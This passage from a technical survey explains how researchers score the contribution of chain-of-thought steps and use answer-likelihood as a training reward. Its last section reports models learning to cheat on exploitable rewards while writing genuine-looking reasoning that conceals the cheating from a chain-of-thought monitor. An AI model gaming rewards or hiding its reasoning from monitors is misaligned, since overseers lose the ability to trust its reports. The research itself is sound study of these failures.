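### Rewriting the same calculation

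The second part of Wang and Reid's study controls content more tightly, but it uses rewritten text. They represented each arithmetic chain as a graph, in which each calculation is a node and arrows show which results it uses. The pen chain has two nodes, 7 × 12 = 84 and 84 − 9 = 75, joined by one arrow. A model then wrote concise and verbose versions of each chain, meant to keep the same graph. The model under test read the question and one version, with the version's numbers masked to prevent copying, and answered.

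The experiments covered four models on eight benchmarks. Verbose versions raised accuracy in 25 of the 32 combinations by a lenient count, which required a gain under only one of two methods for checking the rewrites. When a language model did the checking, accuracy rose in 20 combinations, typically by 1 to 4 points, and 15 of these gains had confidence intervals above zero. Accuracy clearly fell in six. Effects outside arithmetic were sometimes much larger and inconsistent. On a coin-flipping task, verbosity raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B by 16.4 points and lowered that of Qwen3-30B-A3B by 20.6 points.

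In a further test on four mathematical benchmarks, Wang and Reid replaced every number with a placeholder, and the advantage of verbose text grew by a median factor of 3.24. They conclude that prose helps by describing the structure of the problem, beyond supplying numbers to copy. The pen example suggests why:

- The concise version becomes "# × # = #. # − # = #".
- The verbose version becomes "The shop has # boxes with # pens in each, so it starts with # pens. It sells #, which leaves #".

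The reader can still see the question, and the words in the verbose version show which number belongs where. But the two texts no longer have the same content, because masking removed more from the concise one, so the factor of 3.24 measures information that the words duplicated, not an effect of wording alone. Wang and Reid call the result a stress test, since text full of placeholders is also very unusual. They describe the numbers as masked in the main test too, so it isn't clear exactly which change made the effect grow.

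A separate experiment compared verbose reasoning with filler. Qwen3-32B wrote correct solutions to GSM8K problems at several lengths, and six models answered the problems after reading these solutions with the last step removed. In the filler condition, irrelevant but fluent prose padded the concise version to about 119 words. Accuracy was 2.1 to 24.7 points higher with real reasoning of about 139 words than with filler, depending on the model. Padding changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points relative to the unpadded concise version. Wang and Reid's statement that filler recovers none of the benefit is accurate for five of the models, but Mistral-7B recovered 4.9 of the 29.6 points that separated its concise and 139-word results.

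In the same experiment, adding concise reasoning of about 19 words raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over no reasoning, usually far more than any further lengthening did. But nobody checked whether the rewrites had equal content, so some of the advantage of longer versions may come from added information.

### Verifying that the content is the same

Results from rewrites are only as reliable as the check that the rewrites preserve the original content. Wang and Reid's automatic check is a statistical classifier that combines six features, including the ratio of the two texts' lengths, rather than a strict comparison of graphs. On arithmetic benchmarks, it accepted verbose rewrites less often than concise ones, by 18 to 32 percentage points. The language-model judge had the opposite bias, accepting verbose rewrites more often by 2 to 34 points.

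The choice of check affects the result because each check selects different rewrites. Estimates based on the classifier were three to four times as large as those based on the judge. When Wang and Reid kept only rewrites that both the classifier and the judge accepted, the effect typically halved, and it kept its sign in 19 of 43 comparisons. The apparent reversals were all within 2 points of zero, so many of the small effects may be noise.

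To test the judge, they compared it with Claude Sonnet on 5,562 rewrites of GSM8K solutions. The two agreed on 88.3%, but both accepted most rewrites, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is about 71.7%, given how often each judge accepted a rewrite, so kappa is (0.883 − 0.717)/(1 − 0.717) = 0.586, which is usually considered moderate agreement. The most serious error is accepting a rewrite that changed the content. Sonnet rejected about 19.4% of the rewrites, and the local judge accepted 43% of those. Sonnet may have been too strict in some cases, but the local judge accepted too many doubtful rewrites for its approval to guarantee equal content.

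A lenient judge may not distort the comparison if it is equally lenient towards both versions. Wang and Reid repeated the check on the three non-arithmetic benchmarks with a judge from another model family, Yi-1.5-9B. The two judges agreed poorly on individual rewrites (average kappa 0.29), but the effect of verbosity had the same sign in all 24 comparisons.

### Unfamiliar text

A rewrite with exactly the right content can still be off-distribution, meaning that the model reading it would rarely produce such text itself. Wang and Reid tested this with speculative decoding, in which one model drafts tokens and another accepts or rejects each based on the probability it assigns to them. The target model rejected the first token of all 335 verbose rewrites they tried, even when the same model had drafted them under a different prompt. This shows that the rewrites had unlikely openings, but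 it doesn't measure how unlikely the remaining tokens were given those openings.

Unfamiliar text can disturb the reader, as the misspelled pen calculation did. The reader may also make little use of it, which makes the content seem unimportant. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) inserted sentences into chains of thought about decisions. Sentences written by hand or taken from elsewhere had small, unstable effects, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model generated at that point had larger, more consistent effects.

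Asking the model whether a text looks altered is an unreliable way to detect the problem. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four open models that someone might have edited their reasoning. The models usually detected edits only slightly better than chance, and often no better when the edit was a paraphrase. When told that one step had been reworded and asked to find it, they succeeded less than 10% of the time on MMLU-Pro. When the edit was an irrelevant inserted sentence, they found it 42.5 to 89.5% of the time. But a model that can't report a change may still assign different probabilities because of it, so experimenters have to measure how probable the model finds the new text.

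## Measuring the contribution of single steps

The answer-likelihood gain gives one number for a whole chain of thought, but a chain can mix useful steps with mistakes, repetition and dead ends. To score single steps, an experimenter can reveal the chain one step at a time and measure the probability of the target answer after each step.

If the chain has steps z₁ to zₙ, the gain of step k is

gₖ = log p(a|q,z₁…zₖ) − log p(a|q,z₁…zₖ₋₁)

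In the sum of these gains, every term cancels except the last and the first:

g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ = log p(a|q,z) − log p(a|q)

The contributions of the steps add up exactly to the contribution of the whole chain if the baseline is the same model with an empty chain. With any other baseline r, the total also includes log p(a|q) − log r(a|q), which can't be attributed to any step.

In the pen calculation, suppose the probability of 75 rises from 0.20 to 0.50 after "7 × 12 = 84" and to 0.98 after "84 − 9 = 75", and stays there after "The answer is 75". The three steps gain 0.92, 0.67 and 0 nats, which add up to 1.59. The arithmetic is always exact, but a step's gain can be a poor guide to its usefulness, as a messier chain shows:

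| Step | Probability of 75 afterwards | Step gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| "Find the total, then subtract the pens sold." | 0.20 | 0 |
| "7 × 12 = 74." | 0.04 | −1.61 |
| "Wait, 7 × 12 = 84." | 0.50 | 2.53 |
| "84 − 9 = 75." | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| "Check: 75 + 9 = 84." | 0.98 | 0 |

The plan has no gain because it doesn't help the model answer immediately. It may have led the model to write the right equations, but all of the resulting gain is assigned to the equations. The correction has the highest gain, although 1.61 of its 2.53 nats only recover what the preceding mistake lost. The check has no gain because the answer was already almost certain. A complete second derivation in its place would have no gain either, even if it could have produced the answer without the earlier steps.

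The way the gain is divided among the steps also depends on their order. At the end of the chain, "The answer is 75" adds nothing. At the start, it would raise the answer's probability to 0.97, a gain of 1.58 nats, and leave 0.01 for the equations. The Shapley value, which Leo Gao applied to chains of thought in 2023, averages a step's gain over all possible orders. If the two equations count as one unit, they get 0.80 nats and the answer line gets 0.79. But this method requires computing the answer's probability for every subset of steps, or 1,024 subsets for ten steps, and many of these subsets read strangely.

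### Cutting the chain short

A lot of later work builds on two tests that Lanham and colleagues used in 2023. In one, they cut the chain short and made the model answer from what remained. In the other, they inserted a mistake into the chain and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, it may not have depended on the part that was removed or altered.

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, applied the truncation test at every tenth of a chain, from 10% to 100% of its tokens. They let a model write its full reasoning, cut it at each of these points, and added a marker that ends the reasoning. Then they read the probability the model assigned to each answer letter as the next token. They tested three Qwen3 and two gpt-oss models on GPQA Diamond and on all 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro.

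On GPQA Diamond, models scored between 30.8 and 42.3% without reasoning and between 49.0 and 73.1% with the full chain. Accuracy rose most steeply on both benchmarks in the last 40% of the chain. The procedure leaves stated answers in the text, so copying may explain part of this late rise. On 7 to 11% of GPQA Diamond questions, models answered correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with the full chain.

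To find out what produced the improvement, Ballon and colleagues replaced the chain with three controls of the same length. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to no reasoning, across all models and both benchmarks:

| Text given to the model | What it shares with the original | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original chain | Everything | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | Length | −3.9 to +4.2 |
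| Chain for another question | Length and form | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Original tokens in random order | Length and vocabulary | +0.3 to +10.8 |

Most of the improvement therefore depends on coherent reasoning about the question. A shuffled chain may still help because it contains the same numbers and terms as the original, including any stated answer.

Looking at each tenth separately also exposed a formatting problem. Qwen3-8B was less accurate with its full chain than with 90% of it. In 27% of its chains, it wrote a box for the final answer, which biased the forced answer towards the letter A. Because of this box, a step score would have made the last tenth of the reasoning look harmful.

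Interrupting a model can itself cause errors if the model has never had to answer in the middle of its reasoning. A separately trained predictor avoids this because it can learn from incomplete chains. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (Ton, Taufiq and Liu, 2025) uses such a predictor to estimate each step's information gain, meaning how much the step improves the prediction of the correct answer. The method needs no labels for individual steps. On toy arithmetic, GSM8K and the PRM800K set of mathematics solutions, it identified the steps at which models fail more accurately than methods that look only at the final outcome. However, its scores reflect what the trained predictor can use, which may differ from what the model that wrote the chain uses.

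### Letting the model finish

A forced answer also doesn't show what answer the model would reach if it continued from the partial chain. Ballon and colleagues took chains that had led one model to a wrong answer on GPQA Diamond and gave the first fifth of each chain to another, usually stronger, model. The second model answered correctly in 20.8 to 34.1% of cases when it had to answer at once, and in 42.9 to 68.1% when it could continue reasoning.

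Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, therefore score a partial chain by its potential, the probability that the model reaches the correct answer if it continues from there:

pot(z₁…zₖ) = P(final answer is correct | q, z₁…zₖ)

The estimated potential at each point is the fraction of 128 sampled continuations that are correct. When the potential is near 0.50, the standard error of this estimate is about 4 percentage points, so it can miss the effect of a minor step. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a chain of 100 steps requires 12,800 continuations.

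This method can detect the value of a plan. If "Find the total, then subtract the pens sold" raises the share of successful continuations from 60% to 90%, the plan's measured contribution is 30 percentage points. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which also resamples continuations, identified planning and backtracking sentences as important, according to Basu and Chakraborty's *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026).

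Resampling can miss steps that the model needs but always gets right. If the model never fails to work out 7 × 12, writing down 84 leaves the potential unchanged, even though it raised the probability of the answer from 0.20 to 0.50 when the model had to answer immediately. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a long multiplication, which a model may do reliably but can't skip.

Increases in potential also need careful interpretation. Suppose a model is equally likely to write a good next step, after which it solves the problem 90% of the time, or a bad one, after which it solves the problem 10% of the time. Its potential is 0.50 before this step, and the average over all chains is still 0.50 afterward. But nine in ten of the successful chains contain the good step, so their average potential after the step is 0.82.

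Bachmann and colleagues prove that the average potential of correct chains never falls as the chain gets longer. Selecting only correct chains is enough to make the average rise. A jump in potential marks a point where the model could have gone wrong, but the model may have done little reasoning there.

Individual chains often lose potential along the way. Bachmann and colleagues sampled 128 chains for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, kept the correct ones, and left out problems that the model always solved. The table gives the share of chains with each pattern:

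| Model | Steady rise | Sharp rise | Sharp fall | Rise only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning model) | 36% | 36% | 18% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning model) | 15% | 55% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 62% | 9.5% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 40% | 5% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17% | 37% | 40% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 46% | 33% | 6% |

Sharp falls often came from approaches that looked promising but failed. Bachmann and colleagues say that reasoning models pursue such approaches more often. This is true among the Qwen models, but both Llama models had more sharp falls than Qwen3-32B.

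When potential rose only at the end of a chain, the model had usually guessed. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long chain that made no progress, then gave the correct answer, 80, which didn't follow from the chain. Potential sometimes rose sharply at surprising steps. When Qwen2.5-1.5B set up two equations and solved for one unknown, potential changed little, but it rose a lot when the model substituted that value to find the other unknown.

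### Corrupting a step

An experimenter can also change a step instead of stopping before it. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupt one step, delete everything after it and measure how far the model's confidence falls. They use logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

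Let m be the margin between the logit of the correct answer and the highest logit of any other token. The normalised logit difference decay (NLDD) is

NLDD = 100 × (m_clean − m_corrupt) / |m_clean|

A score of 100 means corruption removed the whole margin, and a negative score means corruption increased it. The published formula also divides each margin by the typical spread of the model's logits to make models comparable, but the spread is the same for both margins, so it cancels out.

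Deleting the later steps also affects the score. Suppose that after the complete pen calculation, the model gives 75 a probability of 0.98 and its closest rival 0.01, a margin of 4.58. When the calculation stops after the corrupted step "7 × 12 = 74", 75 has a probability of 0.04 and 65 has 0.40, a margin of −2.30, so the NLDD is 150. But if the calculation stopped after the correct step "7 × 12 = 84", 75 might have a probability of 0.50 and its rival 0.10. The score would then be 65 even though no step was corrupted.

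Ye and colleagues tested three open models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples from each of three tasks. They kept only corruptions that barely changed the length and didn't raise perplexity too much. On GSM8K, the scores were 96.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, the scores were 20.6, 84.3 and −52.5, in the same order. Yet all three models answered at least 99% of the puzzles correctly.

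Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's reasoning on these puzzles interferes with an answer the model has already computed. This conclusion is uncertain because later steps were deleted, and a shorter text might raise Gemma's confidence even if it contained no error.

They also report a "reasoning horizon" at 70 to 85% of the chain, after which steps add little or do harm. The horizon is the position where corruption has the largest average effect, leaving out the opening step. These are the positions they found:

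| Task | Steps in the chain | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

The evidence for a general horizon is weak. Only three of the nine horizons lie between 70 and 85% of the way through the chain, and the full range is 63 to 100%. In two cases the horizon is the last step. In the others, the score has to be lower after the horizon, because the horizon is defined as the highest point. Late steps often state the result, so a late peak could come from copying, as it did in Garcia's experiments.

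### Testing a step in two contexts

Corrupting one step has little effect if the rest of the chain contains the same information. The True-Thinking Score (TTS) of Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, is meant to catch steps that are sufficient for the answer but not necessary. It tests each step after the original earlier steps and again after disturbed versions of them:

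necessity = p(a | original context, step) − p(a | original context, altered step)

sufficiency = p(a | disturbed context, step) − p(a | disturbed context, altered step)

TTS = ½(|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Here a is the answer the model gives after its full chain. To alter a step or disturb the context, Zhao and colleagues add a random nonzero integer between −3 and 3 to the numbers in the text. If the step under test has no numbers, they delete it. They then append the words "The final result is" and measure the model's confidence in a.

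Altering a second derivation of 75 at the end of the pen calculation might lower the probability of 75 only from 0.98 to 0.96 if the original equations come before it. If the earlier equations are instead 7 × 12 = 86 and 86 − 9 = 77, the probability of 75 might be 0.70 with the correct derivation and 0.10 with the altered one. The TTS is then ½(0.02 + 0.60) = 0.31, whereas the step gain was zero.

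Because the formula uses absolute values, a harmful step can score as high as a helpful one. The score measures influence in either direction.

By this measure, most steps have little influence on the answer. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the average score on AIME was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues call steps with a score of 0.005 or less "decorative". On MATH, most of these steps were calculations, and some appeared to verify the answer.

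### How many steps are decorative?

Basu and Chakraborty use a simpler test that needs no access to probabilities. They remove one sentence at a time and count how often the answer changes (necessity), then show each sentence alone and count how often the model still gives the same answer (sufficiency). This also works for closed models, but only on the reasoning that the provider makes visible.

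The two studies classify very different proportions of steps as having no effect:

| Model | Task | Criterion | Steps without effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | MATH | TTS of 0.005 or less | nearly 60% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | MATH | TTS of 0.005 or less | about 35% |
| Nemotron3-Super-120B | MATH | TTS of 0.005 or less | nearly 30% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | GSM8K | Removal leaves the answer unchanged | 98.6% |
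| Claude Opus 4.6 | GSM8K | Removal leaves the answer unchanged | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | GSM8K | Removal leaves the answer unchanged | 91.2% |
| o4-mini | GSM8K | Removal leaves the answer unchanged | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | GSM8K | Removal leaves the answer unchanged | 7.5% |

The criteria explain part of the difference. If removing a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.98 to 0.60, the answer usually stays the same, so Basu and Chakraborty count the step as unnecessary. The same drop would give a TTS of at least 0.19, far above the limit for a decorative step.

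Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high necessity in o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. But Nemotron-Ultra, which they list among the models without such training, reached 88.7% necessity on GSM8K, close to o4-mini's 87.5%.

They also distinguish decoration from "scaffolding", where reasoning raises accuracy but no single step matters. Their main example is Kimi-K2.5, which solved 96% of the GSM8K problems with reasoning and 2% without it. The 2% figure is doubtful because, with three differently worded prompts for a direct answer, the model scored 0% even on judging whether a review was positive or negative, where guessing would give about 50%. It probably failed to give valid answers, so the test doesn't measure how well it does without reasoning.

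### What a low score can mean

A low score has at least three possible explanations. The model may ignore the step, in which case it is decorative. It may use the step but find the same information elsewhere, in which case the step is redundant. Or the edit may disturb the reader, for instance by making it distrust the whole chain and answer from the question. These tests help to tell them apart:

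| Test | Decorative step | Redundant step | Disturbed reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only this step | No effect | No effect | Unpredictable |
| Change every step with the same content | No effect | Large effect | Unpredictable |
| Reword the step but keep its content | No effect | No effect | Some effect |

Redundancy affects how often removing a step changes the answer. Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial tasks with different numbers of clues and tested four models. Removing a step changed Claude's answer in 3% of cases when a single clue settled the answer, and in 35% when clues conflicted, as in a review that praises the story and condemns the acting. A low score on an easy task may therefore reflect how many routes lead to the answer.

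There is also evidence that models can do without many steps at once. Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-TTS half of the steps from chains by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Accuracy on MATH stayed close to its original level, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. If the low-scoring steps had only been backups for each other, removing them together should have reduced accuracy more, though they could still have been backups for steps that remained.

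Zhao and colleagues also trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 chains shortened in this way. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while the average length fell by one third, from 732 to 488 tokens. The paper mistakenly describes this as a 66% reduction, which is about the share of the original length that remained.

The strongest evidence that models ignore some steps comes from cases where the earlier steps were wrong and a later check was correct. In these cases the check was not redundant, yet the model followed the earlier errors. Zhao and colleagues computed the average difference between the model's activations on high- and low-scoring steps and added it to the activations on the check. At the most effective layer, this recovered about 51% of the correct answers. The checks therefore contained information that the model could have used but didn't.

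All tests that edit text still risk disturbing the model reading it. A model may recognise "7 × 12 = 85" as an error and calculate 84 itself, so a step can score low because the model read it carefully. Letting the model continue writing after the edit would reveal such a correction. Replacing the step with one the model generates at that point, as Macar and colleagues did, avoids much of the unfamiliarity of edited text.

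### Dependence between steps

The scores so far measure how each step affects the answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, by Liu and colleagues, also measures how each step depends on earlier ones. A language model first reads the chain and draws a graph of which steps support which. In the pen calculation, "7 × 12 = 84" supports "84 − 9 = 75". If the chain also says "The shop sold about 11% of its 84 pens", that remark depends on the multiplication but doesn't lead to the answer.

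For each step and the final answer, the method compares the model's predictions with all earlier steps, with only the supporting steps, and with only the question. Let D₁ be the dependence on steps outside the stated support, D₂ the dependence on the supporting steps, and D_off the part of the total that belongs to steps leading nowhere. Then

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

inefficiency = D_off / (D₁ + D₂)

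Unfaithfulness and inefficiency can also be computed for single steps. If the answer 75 gets 0.9 nats from "84 − 9 = 75" and 0.1 nats from steps that don't support it, the answer's unfaithfulness is 10%. Inefficiency differs from length, because a long remark adds little inefficiency if the model's prediction of it barely depends on earlier reasoning.

Liu and colleagues tested the unfaithfulness score by giving Qwen3-30B-A3B private information and telling the model not to mention it. When they supplied an answer and said an expert had endorsed it, the unfaithfulness of the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH and from 5.5% to 7.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining several facts. When they supplied an outline of the reasoning, the unfaithfulness of the whole chain rose from 26.0% to 32.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only from 17.7% to 18.9% on MATH.

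Answers with higher unfaithfulness were also more uncertain (rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets). The ceiling problem may explain part of this link, because a prediction that is already almost certain can hardly depend on anything else.

The inefficiency score changed with instructions as expected. On MATH, it was 35.6% normally, 17.7% with instructions to avoid redundant reasoning, and 48.5% with instructions to elaborate on steps that led nowhere. Deleting steps that led nowhere and regenerating the answer changed accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points in eight of ten model-dataset combinations. Such steps can therefore affect the rest of the text without being needed for the answer.

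All of these scores rely on the graph. If the language model that draws the graph misses a supporting step, legitimate dependence on that step counts as unfaithful. Liu and colleagues report similar conclusions when different models draw the graph. This makes random mistakes a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out errors that the models share.

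## Using the score as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several chains of thought for each question, a formula gives each chain a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring chains more likely. Developers usually reward a chain if it ends in the correct answer. This requires an answer checker, which is hard to build for proofs and essays, and it gives no signal on questions the model always gets wrong. A likelihood reward needs only a reference text, and it rises with the probability the model assigns to that text. If the model assigns 75, the answer to the pen question, a probability of 0.01 after one chain and 0.001 after another, the first chain scores 2.30 nats higher, although the model would almost always answer wrongly after either.

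Optimising for the score tests it severely, because training can make a rare exploit common. When the score is used only for measurement, an exploit that appears in one chain in a thousand has little effect.

Suppose the model guesses an answer to the pen question, writes it down and copies it. One guess in five is the correct answer, 75, and the model then gives 75 a probability of 0.97. After any other guess, it gives 75 a probability of 0.01. The average log-probability is −3.69, well below the −1.61 for answering directly, so guessing lowers the score on average. But a correct guess scores −0.03, almost as high as the full calculation at −0.02, and training reinforces both.

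Like Viteri and colleagues' algorithm, most of the algorithms below subtract the average reward of the chains for the same question from each chain's reward. This usually cancels the effect of a weak comparison condition, but not the effects of differences between chains in length, style or stated answers.

### Comparing likelihood rewards

In February 2026, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared several rewards:

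- The log-probability reward is log p(a|q,z), where a is the reference answer.
- The average log-probability reward divides this by the number of tokens in the answer.
- The probability reward is p(a|q,z) itself. On average it equals a reward of 1 for sampling exactly the reference answer and 0 for anything else.
- The group-level reward, from a method called JEPO, averages p(a|q,z) over a group of chains and then takes the logarithm. It is therefore a log of the mean rather than a mean of logs. Each chain's credit is the difference it makes to the group's value.

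They also tested a conventional reward for correct answers, a reward based on the average probability of the answer's tokens, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to give the reference answer without reasoning. They used Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters, two sets of math problems with short answers, and two sets of tasks with long answers.

The table gives Llama's results on MATH and on a set of proofs. For greedy accuracy, the model picks the most likely token at each step. For sampled accuracy, it draws tokens according to their probabilities. Perplexity is computed on the reference answer, so lower is better.

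| Training | MATH, greedy | MATH, sampled | MATH, perplexity | Proofs, perplexity | Proofs, reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 | 3.62 | 474 |
| Correct answers | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 | 3.04 | 9 |
| Average log-probability | 43.7% | 34.8% | 2.3 | 3.06 | 9 |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 | 3.62 | 470 |
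| Average token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 | 3.05 | 9 |
| Group-level* | 43.2% | 35.9% | 3.4 | 3.04 | 34 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 | 3.04 | 5 |

*On MATH, the group-level run used 4 chains per question and the other reinforcement learning runs used 32.

All the rewards worked about equally well for short answers under greedy decoding. With 32 chains per question, every likelihood reward beat the conventional one on three of the four combinations of model and dataset. On the fourth, both log-probability rewards were slightly behind, by less than the variation between runs, although Kwiatkowski and colleagues say that every likelihood reward beat the conventional one.

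When answers were sampled, models trained with the probability and conventional rewards did better than those trained with the log-probability reward. The log-probability reward heavily penalises a model for giving the right answer a probability near zero, so the model learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer. This improves perplexity but makes a sampled answer more likely to be wrong.

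Plain probability failed as a reward on the proofs because it was too small to provide a signal. Before training, Llama gave the reference proofs an average log-probability of −1.29 per token. At that rate, a 200-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹². A chain that doubled that probability would barely change a probability reward, but it would raise a log-probability reward by 0.69 nats.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability is the only reward that works well in every setting, although average token probability came close. For long answers, their only evidence is that the model matched supervised fine-tuning at predicting the reference text, and nobody tested whether the proofs it wrote were valid.

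### Why the reasoning became shorter

Log-probability rewards shortened the reasoning early in training. Its length later recovered on problems with short answers, reaching 299 tokens for Llama on MATH, compared with 327 before training. On the proofs, it fell from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, and never recovered. The model had in effect stopped reasoning, which explains why its perplexity matched that of supervised fine-tuning.

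To find out what started the decline, the researchers sampled 1,000 chains from the untrained model for each of 100 problems per dataset. Among chains for the same question, the reference answer tended to have a lower log-probability after longer chains, so the first updates favoured short ones. The probability reward did not correlate with length in this way. For the proofs, pooling the chains from all questions hid the negative correlation and produced a slightly positive one.

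They offer two hypotheses for why reasoning didn't recover on long answers, but neither is fully convincing. The first is that long chains may take longer to learn because it is harder to tell which tokens helped. If so, penalising short chains should have improved the result, but it preserved length and lowered performance. Keeping the model close to its original version had the same effect. The second is that a long answer may give the model enough positions to compute while writing it, much as filler can. They suggest testing this with answers of intermediate length.

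The untrained model also predicted a proof better from the question alone than after its own reasoning. When the researchers first trained it to predict answers after its own reasoning, the chains settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity still only matched supervised fine-tuning. The JEPO training runs were about ten times as long and eventually did better than supervised fine-tuning, so the limit may be computing power.

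The form of the update may also contribute. It makes high-scoring chains more likely, and it also directly raises the probability of the reference answer after whatever chain the model wrote. The reward can therefore rise while the reasoning gets worse or disappears.

### Rewarding thoughts during pretraining

*RLP* applies the gain to ordinary text. The model writes a thought at a chosen position in a document, then predicts the next token. The reward is the token's log-probability after the thought minus the log-probability that a second copy of the model gives it without a thought. *RLP* trains the model only on the thought's tokens, without the ordinary next-token loss.

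The second copy starts out identical to the model. After each update, its parameters become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the model's new ones, so it follows the model slowly. The paper argues that the model would drift too far from a frozen copy, while a copy kept identical to it would push the reward towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

This reasoning is doubtful because the copy's log-probability is the same for every thought at a given position, so it cancels out of the published update. The copy lets readers interpret the reported reward as a gain, but it can't prevent reward hacking.

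RLP improved the model's benchmark scores. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 30.3% on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks before RLP and 36.0% after it, compared with 30.9% after ordinary pretraining on the same text. After identical further training, the RLP model still led by 42.5% to 39.9%. The higher scores show that the model became more capable, but they don't measure how much its answers depend on its thoughts. A thought could also raise the next token's probability by repeating the topic or imitating the style of the passage.

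### Rewarding steps

Marginal Information Gain (MIG), the stepwise reward that Wang and colleagues designed, uses the average log-probability of the reference answer's tokens. Let ℓₖ be this average after step k, and hₖ₋₁ the highest value before that step. The step earns

gₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − hₖ₋₁)

Under MIG, a model can't increase its reward by lowering the answer's probability and then restoring it. In the pen chain that corrects "7 × 12 = 74", the correction adds 0.92 nats to the score instead of 2.53 (treating 75 as one token).

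Format rules require the model to put its reasoning and answer between separate pairs of markers, write nothing outside them, and divide the reasoning into labelled, non-trivial steps. A chain that breaks the rules gets no stepwise or format reward. The rules guard against answering without reasoning, and against ambiguous boundaries that different parts of the reward could parse differently. They govern layout, so a step can still earn a large reward by stating the answer.

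In the full method, MIG supplements a reward for correct answers and a small amount of supervised training on the model's own correct chains. With a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four text benchmarks was:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63.9% |
| Answer likelihood after the whole chain | 60.5% |
| MIG and format only | 63.0% |
| Full method without supervised training | 64.9% |
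| Full method | 65.1% |

Wang and colleagues say MIG outperforms whole-chain likelihood because it locates progress at particular steps. But the step rewards add up to the highest ℓ in the chain minus its starting value, and the algorithm applies this total to all of the reasoning. MIG therefore differs mainly in scoring the chain at its best point rather than at its end. A variant that did assign credit to individual steps averaged 64.4%, slightly less than the 64.9% for the matching version that didn't. These are all single runs, so the small differences may be noise.

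Because the score is taken at the best point, a chain that reaches 75 and then abandons it keeps its full stepwise reward, and only the reward for correct answers penalises the chain. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that an invalid step can earn credit, and that longer chains have more chances to set a new maximum by luck.

### Rewarding mutual information

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward the connection between a chain and the model's own output, so they need no reference answer. For each question the model writes 16 chains with outputs. The information estimate for output aᵢ and its chain zᵢ is

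log p(aᵢ|q,zᵢ) − log[(1/16) Σₖ p(aᵢ|q,zₖ)]

The estimate is contrastive, meaning it is high only if the output is more likely after its own chain than after the others. It approximates pointwise mutual information and can't exceed log 16, or 2.77 nats. It is zero when all 16 chains make the output equally likely, whether they contain dots or sound reasoning. The researchers divide the estimate by the output's length to avoid rewarding long outputs. They also rescale it and cap the resulting reward.

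They tested it in three settings where a model could earn the task reward by cheating. In one, code earned the reward by passing two visible tests, even if it failed a hidden one. In another, any negative number counted as a correct answer to a math problem. In the third, the model had to translate theorems into the formal language Lean, but trivial statements also passed the check.

Training on the task reward alone led to cheating. In the mathematics and Lean settings, models also learned to write genuine-looking reasoning before a cheating output, although nothing in the reward penalised suspicious reasoning. Adding a reward for satisfying a monitor that read the chains made this concealment worse in all three settings. When the mutual-information reward was also added, cheating disappeared from the coding task, never emerged in mathematics and became less common in Lean. The monitor's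 accuracy stayed high in coding and mathematics, but less so in Lean.

A model could also raise the estimate by copying its output into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues found no such gaming in these runs, so they tried to provoke it. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA with three prompts. One was standard, one explained that reasoning earns a reward for making the answer predictable, and one described the estimate and how to exploit it. They then counted chains that contained at least two copies of the answer:

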